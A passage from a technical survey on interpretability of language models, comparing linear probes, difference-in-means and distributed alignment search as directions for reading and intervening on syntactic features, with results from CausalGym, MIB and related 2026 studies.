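The first-order formula is exact at a language model's final activation $\lambda$. The model has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$, and the probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma(y))$. The log odds of "are" over "is" are therefore $\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{are}) - \gamma(\text{is}))$, and $g$ is the difference between the two words' vectors.

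Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give each binary concept two directions. One is among the word vectors and is shared by pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The other is among the activations and is shared by pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". The word direction is the predictor. They prove that if the next word must be one of such a pair, the log odds are linear in the activation, with the word direction as the weights. The activation direction is used for intervention, because adding it changes the target concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. For example, adding the direction for number would turn "is" into "are" without making "was" or "were" more likely relative to "is" and "are".

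The angle between the direction that reads a concept and the direction that writes it depends on the choice of coordinates, which the model's behaviour does not determine. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation by the inverse transpose of $A$ changes lengths and angles but leaves every probability the same. There is therefore no reason to expect the ordinary dot product between two word vectors to be meaningful. Park and colleagues replace it with a causal inner product, $\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top M y$, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They prove that multiplying a concept's reading direction by $M$ then gives its writing direction. In coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, the two directions are the same.

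The extra effect of the strongest swap also depends on the coordinate system. A full swap has the same effect, $g \cdot \delta$, in all coordinates, but $|g||\delta|$ varies. In coordinates where $g$ and $\delta$ are parallel, $E_{\max}$ equals the effect of a full swap, so the best direction has no advantage over a full swap. The additional 2 in the worked example is therefore partly due to the coordinate system used to measure length.

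The theory assumes that there are enough independently variable concepts to span the space, and it leaves $d$ numbers undetermined in the choice of $M$. For their experiments on LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues set these numbers in the simplest way, which makes $M$ the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. They also read a concept using the difference between word vectors instead of a trained probe. If French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up gender, while the difference between word vectors could not.

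Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, apply a related idea to steering. A probe's weight vector turns activations into scores, so it is a reader, and adding it to an activation treats it as a writer. They call this a type mismatch. Their alternative, dual steering, takes many small steps $\Delta\lambda$, each of which solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta$$

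where $\beta$ is the probe and the matrix is the covariance of the word vectors, weighted by how likely each word currently is. They prove that, among all final activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose next-word distribution is closest to the original.

Several of the concepts Park and colleagues test are inflections, so their work is closer to syntax than most work on steering. After "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", Gemma-3-4B predicts verbs such as "maintain". Adding the probe directly and dual steering could both change this to "maintains". Along the way, adding the probe moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", whereas dual steering moved it mostly from one verb form to the other. The log odds-ratio would not show this difference because it compares only two words. Dual steering is for the last layer, and Park and colleagues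 leave open how the geometry carries over to the intermediate layers, where researchers usually apply probes and DAS.

### When the directions coincide

An LDA probe and difference-in-means give the same direction when $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is parallel to $\delta$. This holds if the activations vary equally in every direction within each class or, more generally, if $\delta$ is a principal axis of that variation. Difference-in-means and the strongest swap give the same direction when $g$ is parallel to $\delta$, meaning that the later layers are most sensitive to the change that separates the two sentences.

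An intermediate case may be more realistic. The later layers also have to read subject number from a noisy activation, so training pushes them somewhat toward reading it as a good classifier would. If they did this perfectly, $g$ would be parallel to the probe's direction. Swapping along the probe would then have the same effect as a full swap, and the strongest direction would lie halfway between the probe and difference-in-means. But the later layers also use the activation for much besides number, and $g$ describes their response to all of it.

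In real models, intervening along the probe direction could have any effect from strongly negative up to $E_{\max}$. Experiments are needed to measure how far apart the two directions are.

### Why a penalty brings a probe closer to DAS

Penalising large weights pulls a probe towards difference-in-means. Sadeghi and Becker write the penalised version of LDA as

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

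where $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the LDA probe. As $\lambda$ grows, $\lambda I$ swamps $\Sigma$ and leaves the difference between the averages. In the worked example, $w_\lambda$ is proportional to $(1+\lambda, -1)$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy from 84% to 81% and raises the effect from −1 to 1.6. At $\lambda = 9$ the figures are 77% and 5.1. The effect approaches 6 but never gets to 8, because no penalty can tell the probe about $g$.

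With another gradient, a moderate penalty can produce a larger effect than either extreme. If $g = (4, -3)$, the effect is 7 for the LDA probe and 8 for difference-in-means, but 9 at $\lambda = 2$, where the probe happens to bisect the angle between $g$ and $\delta$.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain what goes wrong in high dimensions without a penalty. They study linear regression probes, which predict a number from an activation. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

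$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose that there are 100 examples and the target has variance 1. A component with variance 4 and covariance 0.4 gets a weight of 0.1 if there is no penalty. Another component has a variance of only 0.0001 and is unrelated to the target. Chance alone will typically give it a covariance of about 0.001 in a sample of this size, and its weight is then 10. The probe points almost entirely along the unrelated component. With $\lambda/n = 1$, the weights become 0.08 and 0.001.

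As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target. For a binary target, these covariances are proportional to the difference between the class averages, so the weights again point in the difference-in-means direction. In this limit, a component that doesn't covary with the target gets no weight, however large its variance.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the prompt "[name] was born in 19", using the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They fitted probes to predict birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. They then swapped values between people along each direction, as in DAS, and compared the decade the model predicted with the true birth decade of the person the value came from.

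| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in decade after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Errors are mean squared errors, the first on a standardised scale. Swapping along the direction that predicted best left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction predicted worst but was the most effective for intervention. Swapping along either of the other two directions left about half of the error. The penalised probe gave little weight to a component with about 6,700 times the variance of its own direction, so it was not just following the largest source of variation.

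Overfitting could explain why swaps along the unpenalised probe did little in one of Emneby and colleagues' tests, but not in the other. In the first, when they held out a fifth of the prompts, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, worse than the penalised probe's 0.28, so testing on new data would have exposed the problem. The other test used a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, for which they could list every possible sequence up to length eight. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe predicted the probabilities of the hidden states about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, yet swaps along it still did almost nothing. It made an angle of 89.8° with the subspace DAS had found, compared with 28.9° for the penalised probe.

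Emneby and colleagues used some causal information to select the penalised probe. They fitted about a dozen probes with different penalties and picked the one whose interventions worked best on the same data they report. Choosing among a dozen candidates uses far less information than DAS does, so it is striking that one of them lay within 30° of the direction DAS found. But the result comes from one language model and a numerical target, whereas most probes for syntax are logistic. The next section covers CausalGym's sweep over penalties for syntactic features.

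### Detection and steering along the same path

Sadeghi and Becker varied the direction $w_\lambda$ in steps from LDA to difference-in-means, measuring how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly it steered the model. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Because stronger steering also changes unrelated predictions more, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

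Detection was best when the penalty $\lambda$ was about equal to the average variance within a class. At that value, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for difference-in-means. Steering was best at penalties 10 to 316 times larger than the best one for detection. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as difference-in-means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the region where steering was best lay closer to difference-in-means than the region where detection was best.

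Sentiment at first looked like a partial exception, because the best probe steered about as well as difference-in-means. However, the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, probe directions at the same moderate penalty steered only 22–54% as strongly as difference-in-means. The choice of texts can evidently affect this comparison as much as the choice of method. This favours minimal pairs, where the probe and the intervention use the same sentences.

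They also tested a first-order prediction similar to the one above, which assumes that a push affects behaviour only through its component along difference-in-means. Probes near the best one for detection had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with difference-in-means, so under this assumption most of any push along them would have no effect. In each of the six cases, predicted and measured effects across the 14 directions had a correlation of 0.91 or more. The predicted sizes were less accurate, especially in Gemma, where the truthfulness probe had about twice the predicted steering effect.

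In steering, the experimenter can make up for a poor direction by taking a larger step, but a swap fixes the distance at $a \cdot \delta$, which shrinks as $a$ turns away from $\delta$. If only the part along $\delta$ matters, a swap would have $\cos^2$ of the full effect, where the cosine is between $a$ and $\delta$. For cosines of 0.25–0.46, this is 6–21%. The same probes might therefore do even worse in interchange interventions than they did in steering.

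### What the later layers respond to

Both of those experiments vary how a direction is fitted to the activations. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, look at the other ingredient, the response of the layers above. They measure a concept by the total probability $p$ gives to a set of words that express it, which they mark with a vector $r$ of ones and zeros. If $J$ is the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the output scores, then a small move $v$ changes the concept's probability by

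$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by current probability.

The capacity of the direction, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much it changes the output at all. The responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends only on the current probability $m$ of the concept's words. It equals $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.5 when $m$ is one half and 0.01 when $m$ is one in ten thousand. The alignment is the correlation between $Jv$ and $r$, which is positive if the words that gain are the concept's own. The log odds-ratio used for minimal pairs has no responsiveness term, because it compares "is" with "are" no matter how rare both are.

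In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, the output was sensitive to effectively only about 23 to 47 directions at any one point in a text, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 90% more capacity than random ones, and probes had 38% more. By this measure, a large part of a typical probe lies in directions that barely affect the later layers, as Emneby and colleagues found for birth years.

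Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to the 128 directions of highest average capacity. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restriction gives a probe some of the information about the later layers that DAS obtains through $g$, and the resulting probes often steered about as well as difference-in-means. The small loss in accuracy suggests that a feature can be read in many nearly equivalent ways, and that ordinary training does not favor the ones that also work as interventions.

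They also found that the direction that best promotes a concept changes from text to text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine below 0.2, even in later layers. A direction taken from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. If the same were true of syntactic features, no single direction could work well for all sentences, and DAS could learn only what their gradients had in common. Minimal pairs built from one template are much more alike than these open-ended texts, so their gradients may be more similar. Neither this work nor the two before it tested agreement or filler–gap dependencies.

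### Measured angles and what they mean

The angle between two directions shows how much two methods disagree, but it needs to be compared with the angle expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so unrelated directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The angle between DAS and the unpenalised birth-year probe is 84.7°, a cosine of 0.09, and the angle between DAS and the penalised probe is 26.3°, a cosine of 0.90.

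In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) report cosines of 0.01–0.09 between probes and difference-in-means directions for four values, such as social justice, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it. But the two sets of directions came from different contrasts, so they could differ even if both methods worked perfectly. The probes learned whether a question involved a value, whereas the difference-in-means directions recorded how activations changed when a prompt told the model to adopt a persona that emphasised it. Despite the low cosines, the two kinds of direction had almost equally weak effects when Pan and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model. Judges saw more emphasis on the intended value than in the unsteered answer 55.5% of the time with probes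 and 55.2% with the uncorrected persona directions.

The ordinary cosine also counts every dimension alike, including thousands along which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a version weighted by the covariance of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a, b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma_h\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_h\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_h\, b}}$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the values read along two directions from the same sentences. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes trained on one kind of text worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the worked example, the LDA probe and the strongest swap direction are 72° apart, but their readings have a correlation of 0.69. Both directions identify largely the same sentences as plural, but swapping along the LDA probe has an effect of −1, while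 swapping along the other direction has an effect of 8. The weighted cosine is a better measure of how similar two directions' readings are, but it does not measure how well either direction works as an intervention.

A large angle between a probe and an intervention direction is hardest to interpret when no direction works as an intervention. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle and looked for a direction representing whether its solution was correct. By the end of a solution, probes could predict correctness well. In the residual stream, probes, difference-in-means directions and vectors optimised directly for correct answers were about as unrelated to each other as random directions. None of them, including the optimised vectors, reliably improved the model's reasoning. *Operational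 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that none of seven ways of choosing a steering direction for correct answers changed the output as intended, though the evaluations were small. Without a working intervention to compare the probe with, the angle can't show that the probe missed the direction the model uses. The comparison for birth years is more informative because swaps along the DAS direction moved the model's answer towards the source's decade.

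## What the CausalGym benchmark measured

Arora and colleagues published CausalGym, the founding comparison of DAS and probes on syntax, in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. They observe that researchers had previously tested new interpretability methods on one-off datasets. CausalGym takes one direction from each of seven methods and tests them all with the same swap on 29 English constructions in nine language models.

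### From SyntaxGym to 29 tasks

SyntaxGym consists of 33 test suites, each for one grammatical feature. A suite contains fewer than 50 items, too few to train a supervised method and test it on new sentences. But all the items in a suite share the same sequence of slots, called regions. "The author near the senators" comes from an agreement suite whose regions include the subject noun, the preposition, the distractor noun and the verb.

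Arora and colleagues turned each suite into a template by letting the regions of different items combine freely. To make a pair of sentences, they drew two different values of the feature, such as singular and plural, one for each sentence. They gave each sentence a subject and verb matching its own value and filled every other region identically in both. They removed by hand any options that would have produced doubtful English.

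Arora and colleagues excluded two suites on centre embedding because they couldn't be used to make pairs in which both sentences are grammatical. They also merged six suites on reflexive pronouns, which had separate versions by gender, into three. That left 28 tasks, to which they added a new one on pronoun gender ("John walked because" → "he", "Jane walked because" → "she").

For each task, CausalGym has 200 training pairs and 50 test pairs. It uses every pair in both directions, which gives 400 training examples and 100 test examples. No test sentence occurs in the training set. Using both directions balances the classes exactly and makes the comparison fairer to the probe, which learns only from the base sentences and their labels.

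The models are from the Pythia family and range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They suit a study of scale because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. They are small by current standards, and the smallest are poor at grammar. Averaged over tasks, the 14M model assigns a higher probability to the correct next word than to the incorrect one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 6.9B model does so 89% of the time.

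### Scoring a method

Each method returns a separate direction for every layer and region. A region can contain several tokens, so Arora and colleagues make the swap at the last one. They average the log odds-ratio over the test examples for each layer and region, take the highest average in each layer, and then average those scores over the layers.

Suppose a model has two layers and three regions. In the first layer, a method scores 5.0 at the subject noun, 0.2 at the preposition and 0.1 at the distractor. In the second, it scores 1.0, 0.3 and 4.0. Its overall score is the average of the highest score in each layer, (5.0 + 4.0)/2 = 4.5. The method gets full credit even though the best site moved from the subject to the distractor. The site should move this way if attention carries the subject's number forward to the place where the model predicts the verb.

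The residual stream is a bottleneck, so a good method should find a strong site in every layer. The score does not depend on whether two methods succeed at the same site. Picking the best region on the test examples inflates every score, but evidently only a little, since random directions average just 0.01 in the largest model.

### The averages

These are the average scores for Pythia-6.9B over all 29 tasks:

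| Method | Overall log odds-ratio |
|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 |
| Logistic probe | 3.42 |
| Difference-in-means | 2.91 |
| 2-means clustering | 1.87 |
| PCA | 1.81 |
| LDA | 0.27 |
| Random direction | 0.01 |
| *Full swap, for comparison* | 4.20 |

The seven methods rank in this order in all nine models. The DAS score rises from 3.94 in the 14M model to 10.74 in the 1B model and is between 8.9 and 10 in the three larger ones. The probe score rises from 1.16 to about 3.7 over the same range and then levels off.

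Although the probe looks weak compared with DAS, it finds directions that the models use substantially on these tasks. Swapping one number along the probe's direction has between 81% (in the 6.9B model) and 99% (in the 160M model) of the average effect of replacing the entire activation.

LDA's failure is more surprising, because LDA uses the same labels and class averages as difference-in-means. In the larger models, 400 training sentences are too few to estimate its covariance matrix properly. That is probably not the whole explanation, because LDA scores 0.11 even in the 14M model, where activations have only 128 entries and difference-in-means scores 1.04. The weights that cancel noise for a classifier can also spoil a swap, as they did in the two-dimensional example of the previous section.

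### Where DAS pulls ahead

Averaged by type of construction, the scores for Pythia-6.9B look quite different from one another.

| Construction (number of tasks) | Example | DAS | Probe | Difference-in-means | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (4) | The guard/guards behind the managers → is/are | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Reflexives (3) | The farmer/farmers behind the actors embarrassed → himself/themselves | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
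| Negative polarity items (4) | No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any/some | 12.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Garden paths (6) | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian → was/for | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Main or subordinate clause (4) | While the/The lawyers lost the plans → they/full stop | 11.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Clefts (2) | What the young man did/ate was → make/for | 13.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
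| Filler–gap (6) | I know that/what the uncle grabbed → him/full stop | 9.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

A garden path is a sentence that readers tend to misread at first. In "dressed the comedian", "the comedian" looks like the object of "dressed", and "for" is a natural continuation. If there is a comma after "dressed", "the comedian" has to be the subject of a new clause, so a verb such as "was" should follow.

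DAS, the probe and the full swap score similarly on agreement and reflexives. Their scores are closest on agreement across an object relative clause ("The guard that the customers hated" → "is"). This is the only one of the 29 tasks on which the probe scores highest, with 6.16 against 5.82 for DAS and 5.55 for the full swap.

On other tasks, DAS scores much higher than the probe and the full swap. On the simplest filler–gap task, the one in the table, DAS scores 11.15, the probe 3.38 and the full swap 3.39. On "ever" after a subject modified by an object relative clause ("No consultant that the taxi driver has helped has" → "ever"), the scores are 15.05, 6.75 and 6.91, in the same order. On the garden path with a longer noun phrase, "the comedian who told bad jokes", they are 17.55, 1.54 and 2.55.

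DAS averages 9.95 across the 29 tasks and the probe averages 3.42, but the gap between them on almost any individual task is quite different. On the seven tasks about number and gender, DAS averages 4.8 and the probe 4.2. On the other 22, DAS averages 11.6 and the probe 3.2. The gap is wider on those 22 mostly because DAS scores higher there, since the probe's score is only about a quarter lower.

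### One direction against the whole vector

DAS also outscores the full swap on 27 of the 29 tasks. The first-order calculation in the previous section predicts such an excess, because the rest of the vector can counteract the change. It is less obvious what the excess implies about the model.

Converted back to odds, the scores on "ever" across an object relative clause mean that the full swap multiplies the odds of the source's word over the base's by about 1,000 in the geometric average, and the DAS direction by about 3.4 million. At the last layer, a full swap at the final token reproduces the source's own prediction exactly, so its score there measures how far the model's preference moves when it is given the source sentence instead of the base. In the middle layers, a full swap at one position may achieve less, because other positions still hold the base's value. A score several times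 that of the full swap therefore probably means that the DAS direction pushes the model much further towards "ever" than the input "No consultant" would.

DAS's training encourages this. After "I know what the uncle grabbed", a full stop is a reasonable continuation, but so are "from", "and" and many others, and a competent model should spread its probability among them. The cross-entropy loss is nonetheless lowest when DAS moves all of it to the full stop.

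One filler–gap task puts the gap under four layers of reported speech (roughly, "I know what she said he remarked they reported the cop thinks your friend sent"). Pythia-6.9B is close to guessing here, with 52% accuracy. The full swap and the probe both have a log odds-ratio of 0.32, so whether the sentence began with "that" or "what" makes little difference to the model's next word. The DAS direction still scores 4.44, which multiplies the odds by about 85. That effect can't measure how the model handles this dependency, since the model barely handles it. The direction may carry a filler feature that the model uses over shorter distances and loses over this one, or DAS may have found a way to promote full stops that has nothing to do with fillers, and the log odds-ratio can't distinguish between the two.

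The excess is probably so much smaller for number because of the kind of word that differs between the two sentences. In the agreement and reflexive tasks, it is a noun or a name, which changes from pair to pair. In two of the garden-path tasks, it is a verb ("As the criminal slept/shot the woman" → "was/for"). Across these nine tasks, DAS averages 4.6 and the full swap 4.1. In 18 other tasks, the sentences differ by a comma or a few function words, such as "No" and "The" or "that" and "what", and the same few recur in every pair. The full swap again averages 4.1 on those tasks, but DAS averages 12.2.

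This grouping is an after-the-fact reading of Arora and colleagues' per-task scores, and they do not test it. It does fit the way DAS works. When the nouns vary, one direction has to work for many different changes in the activation. If the change is always from "The" to "No", the direction only has to overlap partly with that change and can otherwise point wherever the later layers are most sensitive. The two garden-path tasks with verbs have the same target words, "was" and "for", as the tasks with a comma. With the simple noun phrase, DAS scores 5.37 on the verb version and 16.11 on the comma version, so the target words can't explain the difference. The comma also makes one sentence longer than the other, which may lower the full swap's score, but "No" and "The" don't differ in length, and DAS scores far above the full swap there too. The clefts fit less well, because one of their two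 alternating words is a lexical verb, yet DAS scores two and a half times as high as the full swap.

The unsupervised methods show the same difference between tasks. On the seven number and gender tasks, 2-means clustering averages 0.3, a tenth of the score for difference-in-means, because nouns differ in many ways that affect the clusters more than number does. On the task with "ever" across an object relative clause, both methods score 6.75. Clustering can recover the two classes without labels when a recurring function word makes them this distinct.

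An effect larger than that of the full swap is therefore weak evidence that a method has isolated a feature more cleanly. For the number tasks, the one-dimensional swap and the full swap have similar effects, so a simpler reading is that one direction carries most of the information the model uses. Interpreting the other tasks requires knowing how large an effect DAS could produce with no syntactic feature to find. Arora and colleagues ran a control to measure this, and after they subtract its result, the probe outperforms DAS in most of the larger models.

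### How much depends on tuning

Arora and colleagues tuned both methods' settings on a separate set of sentences in the three smallest models. For the probe, the important setting was the penalty on large weights. The table shows the probe's overall log odds-ratio at each strength of the usual squared penalty, and the difference-in-means score from the main test set.

| Model | No penalty | λ = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Difference-in-means |
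|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 31M | 1.77 | 2.03 | 2.22 | 2.26 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 70M | 1.72 | 1.87 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.70 | 2.57 | 2.12 |

In each row, the score rises to a peak as the penalty increases, then falls back towards the score for difference-in-means. Arora and colleagues leave open why the penalty increases the causal effect. The geometry in the previous section could explain this, since a probe that turns towards difference-in-means can pass close to the strongest intervention on the way. The sweep is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it records only effects.

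Penalizing the absolute size of the probe's weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero, lowered the score. In the 70M model, the best score with the penalty was 0.75, less than half the score without it. This would be expected if the feature is spread over many entries of the activation, because a probe restricted to a few entries would miss most of it.

For each of the larger models, Arora and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and tried two penalties. The lighter one scored higher in five of the six models, including the 6.9B model (3.42 against 3.08). The best penalty may therefore lie below the range they tried, and the published probe scores may be slightly too low. Better tuning would hardly close a gap of more than six points, but it could matter where the methods score nearly the same. For example, the probe narrowly won on agreement across an object relative clause,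 but with the heavier penalty it would have lost, 5.23 to 5.82.

DAS was even more sensitive to its settings, and the size of its lead depends partly on its learning rate and how long it trains. It trains for 100 steps with four examples each. In the 14M model, it scored 1.63 with a learning rate of 0.001, which earlier work had used, and 3.91 with 0.005, which Arora and colleagues chose. The full swap scored 1.40 on the main test set. In the 70M model at the lower rate, DAS scored 2.25 after 25 steps, which is below the best probe, and 5.57 at the end of training.

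### Where the feature acts

The overall score doesn't show where in the model each method succeeds. Arora and colleagues mapped this for two tasks in Pythia-1B, using one DAS direction and one probe direction for each combination of layer and region. DAS finds larger effects throughout, but the regions with the largest effects at each layer are mostly the same for both methods.

In the first task, the subject either does or does not license the negative polarity item "any":

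- No athlete that loved the ministers has landed → any
- The athlete that loved the ministers has landed → some

The effect begins at the first word, then moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and in the later layers to "landed", where the model makes its prediction. The second task is a filler–gap dependency into a distant prepositional phrase. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" should end after "of", but with "that" in place of "who" the sentence needs another word, such as "him". In this task too, the feature crosses several positions before reaching the end of the sentence.

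This agreement matters because the two methods' scores are far apart on these tasks. In Pythia-1B, DAS scores 10.51 on the NPI task and the probe scores 4.33. On the filler–gap task, they score 11.82 and 6.23. If the extra effect of DAS came from a quite different mechanism, one might expect it to appear in different places. But the two maps would overlap somewhat in any case, because neither method can change anything at a position where the base and source activations are identical, or affect the output from a position that no later layer reads. Arora and colleagues also describe the overlap from plots and do not quantify it.

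### How the two mechanisms develop during training

Pythia's developers saved each model at many points during training, so Arora and colleagues could repeat the procedure on earlier versions of Pythia-1B. In the NPI task, an effect appears by step 1,000 at the alternating first word in nearly all layers and at the main verb. At step 2,000, the auxiliary "has" becomes important in the middle layers, and the effect at the first word becomes limited to the early layers. By step 3,000, the word "that" has also become an intermediate location for the effect.

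The filler–gap mechanism takes longer to develop. At step 2,000 it includes the filler itself, the determiner after it and the final token, and the main verb joins only after step 10,000. In both tasks the model first learns to move information directly from the word that differs to the position where it makes the prediction, and later adds intermediate positions. Arora and colleagues conclude from this that the mechanisms emerge in discrete stages rather than gradually.

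The order in which positions join is more certain than how abruptly the changes happen, because a gradual change between two saved versions of the network would look like a jump. DAS also finds some effect at every point tested, including the network with its initial random weights, which has learned no grammar. An effect under DAS therefore can't by itself show when a mechanism arrived. A change in the effect's location is better evidence, particularly because the probe, which never uses the output, finds largely the same locations.

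*CausalGym* compares only the effects of DAS and probe directions, so it doesn't directly measure the angle between them. If two directions have different effects at the same site, they must differ, because the same direction would give the same swap. But different directions can also have equal effects. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, the difference-in-means direction and the gradient direction both had an effect of 6, though they were 53° apart. The directions that nearly tied on agreement could likewise be rather different.

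### Later work and MIB

The basic set-up is still in use. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains one-dimensional DAS at every template position and layer, with the same 100 steps of four examples and the same log odds-ratio as CausalGym. Two changes affect how its scores compare with CausalGym's. It trains only on items the model already gets right, and its summary figure is the best layer's score at a given position, whereas CausalGym averages over layers. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses one-dimensional DAS to study how filler–gap dependencies develop in models trained on about as much language as a child encounters, searching six positions in each of 12 layers.

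MIB, the more general benchmark from 2025, moved away from syntax. Mueller and colleagues test whether methods can locate causal variables in five kinds of task:

- **Indirect object identification:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" → "Mary".
- **Arithmetic:** sums and differences of numbers with up to two digits.
- **Simple multiple-choice questions:** the prompt states the answer, such as the colour of a box, and the model has to pick the matching letter.
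- **ARC:** multiple-choice science questions at school level.
- **RAVEL:** facts about cities, where the method has to separate a city's country, continent and language.

Despite its name, the first task does not test syntax in CausalGym's sense. The two names differ in grammatical role, but a model can succeed by choosing the name that has occurred only once. None of the five tasks tests whether changing a grammatical feature, such as number or the presence of a filler, changes the form of the next word.

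DAS leads on MIB as a whole, as it did on the multiple-choice questions, and it also outperforms sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. The comparison doesn't include linear probes, so it can't confirm or overturn CausalGym's ranking of DAS above them. It does show that DAS also outperforms unsupervised directions in larger models, such as Llama-3.1 8B, and for features that aren't grammatical.

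Researchers have since made progress on the same tasks by no longer restricting themselves to a single linear subspace. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team located causal variables significantly better by first passing the activations through low-dimensional or non-linear maps. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own centre and few directions of variation, without using labels or the model's output. Their method beats selected neurons on five of eight MIB tasks and often comes close to DAS.

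## How much of the search's advantage comes from its access to the output

DAS's large lead on the CausalGym tasks that don't involve number or gender could come partly from the search itself. One way to test this is to measure how well DAS does on a task for which the model should have no mechanism. Arora and colleagues adapted this test from researchers who had faced the same problem with probes.

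### Control tasks for probes

A flexible classifier with enough data can learn almost any labelling of a model's activations, as long as the activations preserve the input. High accuracy may therefore reflect the classifier more than the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of labels but assigns the labels at random. For part-of-speech tagging, each word is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. Nothing in a model's training would lead it to represent these assignments, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

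On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and reached 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer did no better on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

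That last result suggests a weakness in the idea, since the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap made it the least selective method compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

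### "Dog" and "give"

CausalGym can't use random labels for each word, because the correct continuation in its tasks already depends on particular words in the input. Arora and colleagues change the output instead, following a set-up from *Interpretability at Scale*. The sentences and the two classes stay the same, but one class must now continue with "dog" and the other with "give".

For the pronoun task, the procedure is:

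1. Train a DAS direction at every layer and region on pairs such as "John walked because" → "he" and "Jane walked because" → "she", and measure the log odds-ratio on test pairs.
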